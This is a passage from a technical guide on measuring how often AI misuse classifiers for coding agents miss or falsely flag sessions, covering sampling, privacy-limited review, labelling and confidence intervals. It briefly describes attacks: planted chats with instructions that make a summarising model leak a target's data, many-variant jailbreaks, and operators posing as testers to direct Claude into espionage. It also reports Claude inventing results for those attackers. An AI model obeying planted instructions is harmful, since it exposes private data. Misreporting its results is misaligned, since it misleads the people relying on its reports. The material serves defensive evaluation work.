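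### Why unflagged sessions belong in the sample

The sample that requires the least review is the sessions the classifier flagged. In the earlier hypothetical example of 10,000 sessions, reviewers would read only 239 and find 40 misuse sessions and 199 benign ones, which gives the precision (17%). They could also estimate the false positive rate fairly well, because nearly all the other sessions are benign.

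Reviewers who read only the 239 flagged sessions would learn nothing about how much misuse the classifier missed, because they would read the same sessions however much it missed. If the unflagged sessions contain 10 cases of misuse, the false positive rate is 2.0% and the false negative rate is 20%. If they contain 500, the rates are 2.1% and 93%.

### Four ways to draw the sample

A simple random sample can estimate every rate, including prevalence, because each session has the same chance of selection, but it is a slow way to find misuse. If the proportions above hold across a developer's traffic, 1,000 random sessions will contain on average about five misuse sessions, one of them missed by the classifier, and there is a 37% chance that they contain no missed session. Finding 100 missed sessions would take about 100,000 reviews, which at ten minutes each is more than eight years' work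 for one person.

Stratifying by classifier score finds misses faster. Many classifiers produce a score and flag anything above a threshold, so the evaluator can read more of the sessions that scored just below it. Suppose 400 of the 9,761 unflagged sessions are near the threshold and contain eight of the ten misses. Reading 200 of those and 400 of the rest would find about four misses, whereas reading 600 unflagged sessions at random would probably find one or none. The evaluator then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

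The sample still has to include low-scoring sessions, because a classifier that doesn't recognise a technique may give a session that uses it a very low score. These sessions also make the estimate unstable. Each of the 400 low-scoring sessions represents about 23 others, so a single miss among them would raise the estimated number of misses from about 8 to about 31.

Stratifying by kind of user gives a separate error rate for each group. If security work makes up 4% of sessions, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 40 security sessions. The evaluator can instead take 500 sessions from security accounts and 500 from everyone else. The evaluator has to define the groups using information the developer has before anyone reads a session, such as access level, product or account age. To catch attacks split across several sessions, the evaluator can sample accounts rather than individual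 sessions and include every session from each account.

Reviewers can also use a second detector, such as another model, a victim's report or an account investigation, to select unflagged sessions to read. Suppose they find misuse in six of 100 sessions selected this way, and the classifier flagged 40 other known misuse sessions. The classifier then missed 6 of 46 known misuse sessions, so its miss rate is at least 13%. The true rate may be higher because both detectors may overlook the same attacks. Reviewing a random sample of the sessions that neither detector flagged lets reviewers estimate the true rate, though only roughly if the sample is small.

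### What each privacy arrangement lets a measurer see

All four designs require a person, or at least a model, to read the chosen sessions. In practice, the developer's promises to customers determine which sessions are available.

| Arrangement | What a measurer can see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff traffic | Whole sessions | Most attackers, and much of the public's work |
| Opted-in accounts | Whole sessions or summaries, depending on the consent | Enterprise users, and anyone who opts out to hide |
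| Time-limited retention | Whole sessions, mostly through automated review | Older sessions that nobody flagged |
| Automated summaries | Descriptions and counts of groups | Rare behaviour |
| Data kept by the customer | Alerts, and whatever the customer reports | Most content, flagged or not |

The developer can check for these biases without reading any sessions. Because the classifier runs on all traffic, the developer can compare the share of sessions flagged in the sample with the share flagged elsewhere. A large difference means the sample is unrepresentative, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is representative, since two groups can have the same flag rate and very different amounts of missed misuse.

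### Staff traffic and the Wink study

A company can usually read its own employees' sessions. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied such sessions at Meta, where thousands of developers use an in-house coding agent. It looked for misbehaviour by the agent, such as ignoring instructions, repeating itself in a loop or failing to use tools correctly, rather than misuse by the user, but the same sampling design could be used to study misuse.

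The researchers read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked "Dislike" and sorted the problems into categories. They then prompted language models to detect each category and required at least 80% precision. They ran these classifiers on 10% of daily production traffic (about 8,000 sessions) and on a random sample of 42,920 sessions from five consecutive weeks. The classifiers flagged at least one problem in about 29% of the random sample.

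The categories here came from complaints and the counts from the random sample. Misuse is harder to count from a random sample because it is much rarer. If 0.5% of sessions involved misuse, a sample of 8,000 would contain 40 cases. A detector that caught all 40 but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the benign sessions would report about 80, double the true number. Complaints reveal only false positives, since a wrongly blocked programmer may click "Dislike" but an attacker who got what they wanted won't.

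Staff also don't represent the public well. Few employees use their employer's agent to attack strangers, so staff traffic provides little evidence of how often a classifier misses misuse. It is more useful for measuring false alarms, though the measured rate may be too low if staff mostly write ordinary product code, or too high at an AI company whose staff write attacks for safety tests.

### Opted-in accounts

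In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran studies of user data for three outside research groups. One of them, the AI evaluation non-profit METR, studied how much time coding agents save. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), METR's study drew on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May. All came from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, as the pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR received only group descriptions and counts.

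A classifier measurement based on the same accounts would probably underestimate both error rates. It would leave out companies' internal security teams, whose work probably causes many false alarms, and any attacker careful enough to change a privacy setting.

### Thirty-day retention

A developer can avoid the bias of sampling only users who consent by keeping everyone's data for a limited time. Anthropic has done this for its Fable and Mythos models since 9 June 2026. Its *Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform, including cloud services run by other companies. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works.

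The rule mainly affects businesses that previously had zero data retention, meaning the provider didn't keep their prompts or outputs. Anthropic already kept consumers' data. For now, it lets some eligible businesses use the Fable models with zero retention, so the retained data has gaps. The real-time classifiers still run on those businesses' traffic, but Anthropic keeps no sessions for reviewers to check later.

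A developer may also restrict who can read retained sessions. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a retained conversation by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. To measure how much misuse a classifier misses, a developer would need a similar process for randomly chosen unflagged sessions, or would need to have a model judge read them.

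The deletion deadline also biases the sample. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the data unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it, so a team that began a study two months late would find mostly flagged sessions. In the running example, the 239 flagged sessions might remain, but the ten missed ones would be gone. Evaluators should draw and label the sample before the deadline and keep the counts. Even then, they may see only part of a slow attack, and a victim's report may arrive after the evidence has been deleted.

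OpenAI's API has a similar default. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their content left out. For those customers, OpenAI reserves the right to impose other arrangements on particular models, and they differ in what they would let a measurer estimate:

- **Safety Retention** lets OpenAI keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Reviewers could calculate precision from this, but not the miss rate.
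- **Private Retention with Private Safety Processing** keeps encrypted content on OpenAI's infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. If OpenAI draws that sample at random, it could support an estimate of misses, though a model would have to do the labelling.

### Data that stays with the customer

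Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found 30-day retention difficult to accept. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, and the system doesn't require human review by Anthropic. The system covers Claude Code and entered public beta in November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

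This arrangement gives the customer the best evidence for measuring errors. A bank's security team can find out whether a penetration test had approval, which a reviewer at Anthropic usually can't tell from a transcript. The bank could therefore label sessions by actual harm more accurately. But Anthropic can't calculate precision across customers unless they report what they found, and those who report may not be typical. A customer responsible for the misuse would also have a strong incentive to report that the flag was a false alarm.

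Reviewing flagged sessions doesn't reveal misuse the classifier missed, so customers would also have to read a random sample of their unflagged sessions. They could do this without sharing any content by running the same sampling program and sending back only the four counts needed to calculate the error rates.

*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI sees the category and severity of an alert but not the content behind it, though customers can choose to share content when they appeal. Appeals would make a badly biased sample, because customers mostly appeal flags they believe were wrong, and missed misuse produces no flag to appeal.

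### How Clio summarises conversations

Developers can also have a model read the sessions and show people only a summary. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Extract features.** A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details. For the date-parser session, the answer might be "fix a crash in a date function". Ordinary software computes simpler features, such as the number of turns.
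2. **Group similar answers.** Clio converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then puts answers with similar numbers into the same cluster.
3. **Suppress small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
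5. **Audit.** Another model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still reveal private information.

Clio then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, far less than paying people to read them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They took a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, including unflagged ones, and had a second model score how concerning each one was. They compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the researchers found likely errors. The classifiers had wrongly flagged several clusters of programming questions related to security or networking, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit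 text.

This method shows engineers which topics to investigate, but it doesn't give the classifiers' error rates. The results depend on the second model being right, and the conversations were consumer chats rather than agent sessions.

### Why Clio struggles to count rare misuse

Suppressing small clusters protects people whose conversations are unusual, but it can also hide misuse, because misuse is unusual too. Suppose 0.5% of 250,000 coding sessions are misuse, and these 1,250 sessions are spread evenly over 40 techniques. Each technique then has about 31 sessions. If the minimum cluster size is 50, Clio could discard the cluster for every technique, and an analyst would see no misuse.

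Larger clusters can also hide misuse. Clio may group a session that scans a stranger's server with thousands in which administrators scan their own, and give the cluster a description that fits the administrators. Tamkin and colleagues themselves say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

In its guidance for the 2026 pilot, Anthropic warns against using clusters to measure how common a harm is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters and the descriptions tend to overstate safety problems. It recommends asking a multiple-choice question about every conversation and counting the answers. To measure a classifier's error rates, a researcher could ask whether each session was misuse and combine the answer with the classifier's verdict.

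The minimums can still hide a classifier's misses, because Anthropic also suppresses small combinations of categories. In the running example, a minimum of 50 would hide both the 40 misuse sessions the classifier caught and the 10 it missed. Readers could subtract the two visible counts from 10,000 to get the total of 50 misuse sessions, but they couldn't tell how many the classifier missed. A sample ten times as large would contain about 400 catches and 100 misses, enough to publish both counts, though perhaps not the misses for a particular technique. Because Anthropic also sets a minimum number of accounts, a single attacker with hundreds of sessions would stay hidden at any sample size.

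The developer's own safety team has fewer of these problems. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size thresholds and the privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The team can therefore count rare misuse that outsiders can't, although the investigations still exclude some customers with zero retention.

### Clio-style studies of coding agents

Anthropic has since used this kind of analysis on coding agents. An early study covered 500,000 interactions split between Claude Code and Claude.ai, and estimated that 13% of the Claude Code conversations were for enterprise work. A later one covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. These studies and METR's examined how people use the agent and did not measure misuse classifiers' error rates, but they show that automated summaries can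 cover hundreds of thousands of agent sessions.

In the pilot, Anthropic also found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The outside research groups first tested their questions on a public set of chats, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic.

Before sharing the results, Anthropic also removed or edited 1.8% of METR's clusters, which covered about 3% of the conversations. Among misuse clusters, it withheld details only where they described how users got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible, but those clusters would be the most useful for measuring misses.

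### Pressure for stronger privacy

Clio's protections may also need to be stricter. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that plants chats resembling a target's. If the minimum cluster size is 50, an attacker can plant 49 chats and let the target's chat complete the cluster. The planted chats also contain instructions that make the summarising model reveal the target's details. The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of the synthetic target chats when the attacker knew only the person's age, gender and one symptom.

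Anthropic considers such an attack impractical on the real system because the planted chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that giving outside researchers access creates new attackers who know a study's design in advance. An outside team that audited the pilot's data for two weeks couldn't identify any users, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will hide more of the rare misuse.

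Differential privacy instead offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. The developer adds random noise to each published count, so that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues found this difficult to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but it works well for large counts.

The noise added to protect privacy can be larger than a small count. Suppose a developer wants to protect whole accounts and includes at most 20 sessions from each. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1), the standard method adds noise that is within 60 of zero 95% of the time. That would change the count of 9,751 benign sessions that the classifier didn't flag by less than 1%, but the count of ten missed sessions could come out anywhere from −50 to 70. The noise doesn't grow with the sample, so in a million sessions with 1,000 misses, it would change the count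 of misses by only about 6%. A developer could publish a useful figure at that scale, but a model would have to label nearly all the sessions.

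## Establishing which sessions were misuse

To score a classifier on a sample of sessions, someone must first label each session as misuse or not. This is hard because authorised testers and intruders run the same commands. A transcript records what the agent did, but it rarely shows who owned the server or whether the owner had given permission.

A user on a public question-and-answer site was testing "my website" with Hydra, a password-guessing program, and asked how to make the guesses seem to come from many IP addresses, which would get around a limit on login attempts. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Request, Different Boundary* that their experts classed this as a high-risk request that a model should refuse. That label makes sense under a policy that blocks password attacks whoever asks. But if the user did own the site, nobody would have been harmed, and the post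 doesn't establish whether they owned it.

The policy label and the harm label therefore need different evidence, and the harm label is harder to assign. Jones, Fredrikson and Kolter (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, argue that an agent can't reliably verify that a security test is authorised. In their example, Claude Code declines to test Wikipedia's login system for that reason. A reviewer with only the transcript can't verify authorisation either, but has time to look for evidence elsewhere.

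| Source of labels | What it can establish | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | What the agent did, and whether the policy allows it | Permission; steps in other sessions | Hours of specialists' time |
| Model judges | The same, for far more sessions | The same, plus cases that all the judges get wrong | Computing, and human checks |
| Identity checks | Who the customer is | What a vetted customer is doing today; stolen accounts | Vetting each applicant |
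| Appeals | Facts that only the user has | Every session without a flag | Checking the user's evidence |
| Account investigations | Links between sessions; victims | Attacks that nobody suspected | Days or weeks per case |
| Planted sessions | The purpose, with certainty | Attacks the writers didn't think of | Writing and running each case |

### Expert reviewers

The best evidence on how much experts agree about dual-use requests comes from *CyberDualEval*. Saebo and colleagues had three security experts rate all 430 proof-of-concept tasks on the four-point scale described earlier. The experts followed written guidelines and could answer "uncertain". Pairs of experts gave the same rating 52.5% of the time, and 82.4% of the time they agreed on whether a task was safe (1 or 2) or risky (3 or 4). Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.615.

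In about one in six comparisons, two experts disagreed about whether the task was risky at all. Experts would probably agree more often on ordinary coding sessions, because every task in this set is borderline. But these experts were answering a technical question about how close a demonstration comes to a working attack, and a user's purpose is harder to judge.

The experts chose "uncertain" in only 24 of 1,290 ratings. Offering an "undetermined" label therefore won't capture all the doubtful cases, and a measurer should also apply it whenever reviewers still disagree after discussing a session. Asking reviewers how confident they are may not help much. In *DelegationBench* (2026), which is about permission rather than misuse, three people judged how an agent should respond in 156 scenarios. One reported a confidence of 5 in all but one scenario, while another averaged 3.3. Those two chose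 the same response only 65% of the time.

Reviewers are much more reliable when they have the fact that decides the label. In *SecJev* (2026), two reviewers answered 280 security questions. On the 180 that a tool's text or an explicit policy settled, they always agreed with each other and with the reference labels. On the other 100, whose reference labels came from the source datasets, they agreed with each other 81 times, and 14 of those shared answers contradicted the reference. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a similar contrast with *DelegationBench*. When the scenario stated what the agent was allowed to do, a human and a model judge agreed on 97 of 100 labels for whether the agent had exceeded those limits. Finding out whether a server's owner agreed to a test will usually improve a label more than adding another reviewer.

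Experts could agree perfectly on their ratings even if the rubric measured the wrong thing. Saebo and colleagues checked their rubric by giving two models a working proof of concept and asking for a full exploit. Demonstrations rated 4 raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. Demonstrations rated 3 raised DeepSeek's successes from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. The demonstrations that experts rated highly would therefore help an attacker.

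Most of the work of labeling a session is reading it. A session of 100,000 tokens is roughly 75,000 words, which takes about five hours to read at an ordinary speed. A reviewer can read the user's messages and search the commands for any that access another machine in ten minutes, but not much more. A model-written summary saves time but brings the model's mistakes into the human label.

If measurers kept only the sessions on which all reviewers agree, they would remove from a sample of real traffic many of the sessions on which a classifier is most likely to be wrong. This filter is sensible for a benchmark, such as the one by Yang and colleagues. Three experts reviewed 300 candidate requests for it, and the final set of 150 contains only requests that all three accepted.

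### Model judges

A model judge can label thousands of sessions in the time an expert takes to read one, and several judges can vote. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, had five models from four vendor families sort 3,133 prompts, with three votes deciding each label. The judges' agreement on the resulting prompt bank was 0.876 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance. That is far above the experts' score in *CyberDualEval*, but the judges had an easier question. They had to decide whether a prompt was a request for working software or only for knowledge, which is usually clear from the prompt itself.

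Agreement scores can also be misleading when nearly every case has the same label, as in a random sample of coding sessions. Kappa can be misleadingly low. In one of Young and Moody's source benchmarks, it was −0.001 even though all 473 prompts received the same consensus label. The percentage of matching labels can instead be misleadingly high. If two judges each label five of 1,000 sessions as misuse but choose no sessions in common, their labels still match on 99% of the sample. Evaluators should publish how many sessions both judges called misuse and how many only one did.

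Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) analysed four AI agents that had each examined the same 2,737 warnings from automated code scanners and decided which were real vulnerabilities. All four were wrong on 574 of them. If each agent had made errors independently, at its own error rate, all four would have been wrong on about 120.

The benchmark's answers may be incorrect for some of the 574 warnings on which every agent was marked wrong. One PHP repository accounts for 265 of them. The benchmark treats only 5% of that repository's warnings as real, although the code that the agents cited looks exploitable. Without that repository, every agent was marked wrong on 309 warnings, still almost five times the expected number of about 65.

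No voting rule can correct an error that every judge makes, and the person measuring the classifier would see a unanimous verdict. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of misuse sessions. A majority vote misses 2.8% if their errors are independent, but 10%, the same as a single judge, if they all miss the same sessions.

Dar's four agents shared errors even though they ran on models from three different companies, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All four did badly on some subjects, such as one group of warnings about code that runs in the browser, where each was right only about a quarter of the time. Judges of misuse could also share a weakness, such as believing a user who claims to be a penetration tester. Dar's agents were judging code rather than users, so the size of the effect may be different for misuse.

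People should review a random sample of the sessions on which the judges were unanimous, as well as the sessions on which they split. Many teams would have people review only the split sessions, but in Dar's data that rule would have caught none of the 574.

### Circular labels

Shared errors bias the measured error rates most when the judge shares them with the classifier it is scoring. In the running example, the classifier catches 40 of 50 misuse sessions and misses 10. Suppose a judge overlooks eight of the 50. If the classifier also missed all eight, the judge finds 42 misuse sessions, of which the classifier missed two, and the false negative rate appears to be 4.8% instead of 20%. If the eight are instead spread proportionally over the classifier's catches and misses, the judge is just as accurate overall, but the estimate stays at about 20%.

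A judge can come to share the classifier's errors in several ways:

- **The same policy text.** This is unavoidable for policy labels, which are supposed to follow the policy. But a vague phrase may lead the judge and the classifier to the same misreading, and the policy can't supply harm labels at all.
- **The same training data.** If both learned from one collection of attacks, both may overlook attacks unlike those in it. The same goes for a classifier trained on the judge's own labels.
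- **The same model.** A disguised request that fools a model acting as the classifier will probably fool it again as the judge.
- **The verdict itself.** Reviewers who can see that the classifier flagged a session may look harder for misuse in it.

Testing a classifier on records of banned accounts can be circular too. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, about 80% of which had misused Claude Code. Anthropic found the accounts partly through its automated safeguards and then used the findings to update its classifiers. Testing those classifiers on these accounts would count in their favour attacks that the safeguards had already caught and attacks that the updates had taught them to catch. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, which probably leaves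 out many brief or well-hidden attempts.

### Identity checks and appeals

Trusted-access programmes can confirm details that a transcript lacks, including who a customer is and sometimes which organisation the customer works for. The measurer can then tell which policy applies, but a verified customer's session may still be misuse. OpenAI still holds members of its programme to its usage policies, and lists unauthorised testing among the activities the programme aims to prevent.

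An attacker can also have respectable credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed that two of the companies they had broken into had paid them bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. Two members of an espionage group were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company. Other groups have tried to get access to restricted models through trusted-access programmes.

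Stolen credentials cause a different error. One hacktivist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys, rotating them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. A check on a key's owner would have found a legitimate customer. Labelling every session on the account as misuse after the theft was discovered would also have been wrong, because some of the sessions were the owner's.

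The most useful document is one that names the target, such as a signed agreement listing which servers a tester may attack and when. The measurer can compare that list with the addresses in the agent's tool calls. The measurer can't do this if a programme records only the applicant's name and employer.

Appeals can be an easy way to collect such documents, because the user has a reason to send them. But an attacker can send a forged contract, and failing to appeal doesn't prove misuse, since a legitimate tester may have switched to another model. Instead of waiting for appeals, the measurer can ask a random sample of flagged users for the same evidence. If a user doesn't reply, the measurer can use other sources to label the session or leave it undetermined.

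### Account investigations and the espionage case

Some labels require evidence from many sessions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a fuller account of the Claude Code attacks described earlier. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also relied mostly on open-source penetration-testing tools.

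A reviewer reading one of these sessions could reasonably have labelled it an authorised test. But the wider activity involved intrusions against many organisations at once, including government agencies, with several operations a second at the peak. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Its investigators then spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as they identified them, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. They also notified affected organisations, which can say whether they ever hired a tester.

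A longer checklist of attack techniques wouldn't have replaced that investigation. Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum risk score, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. The group differed in how it had chained the techniques together to run with little human help.

During the campaign, Claude often overstated its results to the attackers and sometimes invented them, for instance when it claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. A label that depends on whether an attack succeeded therefore needs confirmation from the target's side.

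Investigations produce reliable misuse labels but few benign ones, because they start from suspicion. They also favour large or unusual operations, and Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical misuse. The best cases for measuring how often a classifier misses misuse are those that began outside the developer's own detection systems. For example, one investigation in that report followed a tip from an outside research group about a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic.

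### Planted sessions

Evaluators who write a session themselves can be certain of its purpose, but they still have to check that the misuse took place. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem, tools that attack the person whose agent installs them, and used language models to write 1,300 malicious examples. A checking program ran each tool in a controlled environment and accepted it only if the damage occurred, for example if a dummy server received the stolen file. Many tools generated without that check did nothing harmful. Only 2% of one model's tools for hijacking a computer's processor worked. An evaluator who labelled tools by what the model had been asked to write would have counted the harmless ones as missed attacks.

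Their benign examples needed a different check because they were real tools from public collections and nobody knew for certain they were harmless. A combination of six scanners flagged more than half of the collections' code repositories in every category. Two of the researchers independently read the code and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen flagged tools, discussed suspicious cases, and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

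Finding no malicious tools in 200 means that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1.5% of the flagged tools were malicious, provided the two researchers would have recognised every malicious one. Hu and colleagues accept that the researchers may have missed a few. The check supports their conclusion that most of these flags were false alarms. A measurer could do the same with flagged sessions, but a session's purpose may not appear in the transcript, whereas a careful reader can find a tool's harmful behaviour in its code. Two people could read 200 sessions, find nothing explicit and still mistake several intrusions for legitimate work.

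Planted sessions are also good for testing the people and models that assign labels. The measurer mixes them unmarked into the review queue and can later use each reviewer's or judge's error rate to help correct the calculated rates. The measurer can also compare a judge's accuracy on planted attacks that the classifier caught and on those that the classifier missed. If the judge does much worse on the missed attacks, its labels are probably circular.

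Some of the planted sessions should come in pairs with identical transcripts, where the server's owner agreed to the test in one session but not in the other. The correct harm label from the transcript alone is "undetermined" for both, so a reviewer who confidently labels either one benign or misuse is guessing.

### Labelling one ambiguous session

Suppose a user on a standard account tells a coding agent that they work for a security firm and that a client wants its test server checked. The agent scans the server, guesses the administrator's password and copies ten rows of a customer table as proof. The classifier doesn't flag the session. A team could label it as follows.

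1. **Write the rules first.** A harm label of benign requires the owner's agreement, covering this server and this date. A label of misuse requires the owner's denial or independent evidence of an attack, such as a ransom demand. Anything else is undetermined once the deadline for evidence has passed.
2. **Screen with model judges.** Three judges, none built on the classifier's model, read the session and all call it harmless because they believe the opening message. It reaches human reviewers only because the team sends them a random tenth of the unanimous sessions.
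3. **Have two experts review it separately.** They see neither the classifier's verdict nor each other's labels. Both give it a policy label of misuse, because Anthropic's policy, which the team is using, lists password attacks as high-risk dual use. For the harm label both choose "undetermined", and they write down the missing fact: whether the owner agreed.
4. **Look at the rest of the account.** In the same week the user tested four other servers, which belong to different companies. That pattern fits a busy tester as well as it fits an intruder.
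5. **Ask for the missing fact.** The user sends a contract that names the client but not the server. The team asks the client to confirm and has no reply by the deadline.
6. **Record the labels and their sources.** The session is a miss against the policy and undetermined against actual harm. If the client answers next month, the team can change the harm label and recalculate.

### Reporting a range

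Undetermined sessions should stay in the results. Suppose the team has applied this procedure to all 10,000 sessions in the running example, with these harm labels:

| | Misuse | Benign | Undetermined | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 30 | 149 | 60 | 239 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,736 | 20 | 9,761 |

Each rate then has a lowest and a highest possible value, depending on what the 80 undetermined sessions really were.

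| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 45% |
| Precision | 13% | 38% |

The false negative rate is lowest if every undetermined session that the classifier flagged was misuse and every one it didn't flag was benign (5 misses out of 95 misuse sessions, or 5%). It is highest if the reverse is true (25 out of 55, or 45%). A common shortcut is to count all 80 undetermined sessions as benign and then all 80 as misuse, but this gives a range of only 14% to 22%, which greatly understates the uncertainty. Dropping the 80 sessions also gives 14%, with no range to show the uncertainty.

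The false positive rate barely changes, so a team can publish a fairly exact figure for it even when the same labels leave the false negative rate almost unknown.

The ranges also show which undetermined sessions are most useful to investigate. If the team settled only the 20 without a flag and found that five were misuse, the false negative rate would lie between 10% and 25%. If it instead settled only the 60 with a flag and found that ten were misuse, the rate would lie between 11% and 38%, and the team would have done three times as much work.

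## Calculating the rates and their uncertainty

The error rates are simple to calculate once reviewers have labelled a sample of sessions, but estimating their uncertainty takes more work, especially for the false negative rate, which may be based on a single missed session.

Suppose a coding agent handles 1,000,000 sessions in a month and its misuse classifier flags 20,000 of them. Reviewers label a random 1,000 of the flagged sessions and find 50 cases of misuse. They also label a random 10,000 of the unflagged sessions and find one case. For now, assume that every label is correct.

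### From labels to rates

Each labelled session represents 20 sessions if it was flagged (20,000 ÷ 1,000) and 98 if it was not (980,000 ÷ 10,000).

| | Sessions | Labelled | Misuse found | Estimated misuse | Estimated benign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Not flagged | 980,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 98 | 979,902 |

The rates follow from the last two columns:

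- Precision is 1,000 of 20,000, or 5%.
- The false positive rate is 19,000 of 998,902, or 1.9%.
- The false negative rate is 98 of 1,098, or 8.9%.

This is a stratified estimate, and each separately sampled group is a stratum. For any number of strata, the estimated amount of misuse is

N₁ × x₁/n₁ + N₂ × x₂/n₂ + …

where N is the number of sessions in a stratum, n is the number labelled and x is the number of those that were misuse. The evaluator can sample the strata at very different rates, but has to know the size of each one and draw at random within it.

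Overall accuracy, the share of sessions that the classifier got right, is useless here because a classifier that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than the 98.1% in this example. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, built a simple keyword filter that was almost 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

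### The uncertainty from one missed session

The labels give a precise estimate of the false positive rate. Finding 50 misuse sessions in 1,000 gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of about 3.7% to 6.5%, so the number of false alarms is between about 18,700 and 19,300, and the false positive rate is between 1.87% and 1.93%.

The false negative rate is far less certain. The 95% interval for the number of missed sessions runs from about 2.5 to 546, so the rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 35%, even if the 1,000 caught sessions were known exactly. If the classifier had missed 546 sessions, a sample of 10,000 would contain 5.6 of them on average, with a 2.5% chance of containing one or none. If it had missed an average of 2.5 sessions over many such months, the chance of finding one or more in the sample would be 2.5%.

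A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which here gives a false negative rate between −7% and 25%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found the same kind of impossible limit in a legal document-search contest. The shortcut gave one team an upper limit of 107% for recall, although the team had missed several documents known to be relevant.

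Webber recommends simulating the possible counts instead. A computer draws thousands of misuse counts for each stratum that are plausible given the labels, calculates the recall for each pair of counts, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. In this example, that gives a false negative rate between about 1% and 32%. The interval also allows for uncertainty in the caught sessions, which widens it very little.

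Small samples can make a classifier look perfect. If the classifier missed 98 sessions, a sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own work an incentive to label fewer sessions.

The rule of three gives an upper limit when reviewers find no misuse. If a share p of the sessions is misuse, the chance that n random sessions contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

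n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. *Missing data as data*, which credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, treats the range from 0 to 3/n as a 95% confidence interval. If the 10,000 sampled unflagged sessions had contained no misuse, the classifier could still have missed up to 294 misuse sessions. The developer should then report a false negative rate "below 23%" rather than "0%".

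### Splitting the unflagged sessions by score

The evaluator could instead use more of the same 10,000 labels on the unflagged sessions that the classifier scored as most suspicious. For example, reviewers could label 5,000 of the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged sessions and 5,000 of the other 960,000.

| Unflagged sessions | Number | Labelled | Misuse found | Estimated missed | Upper limit |
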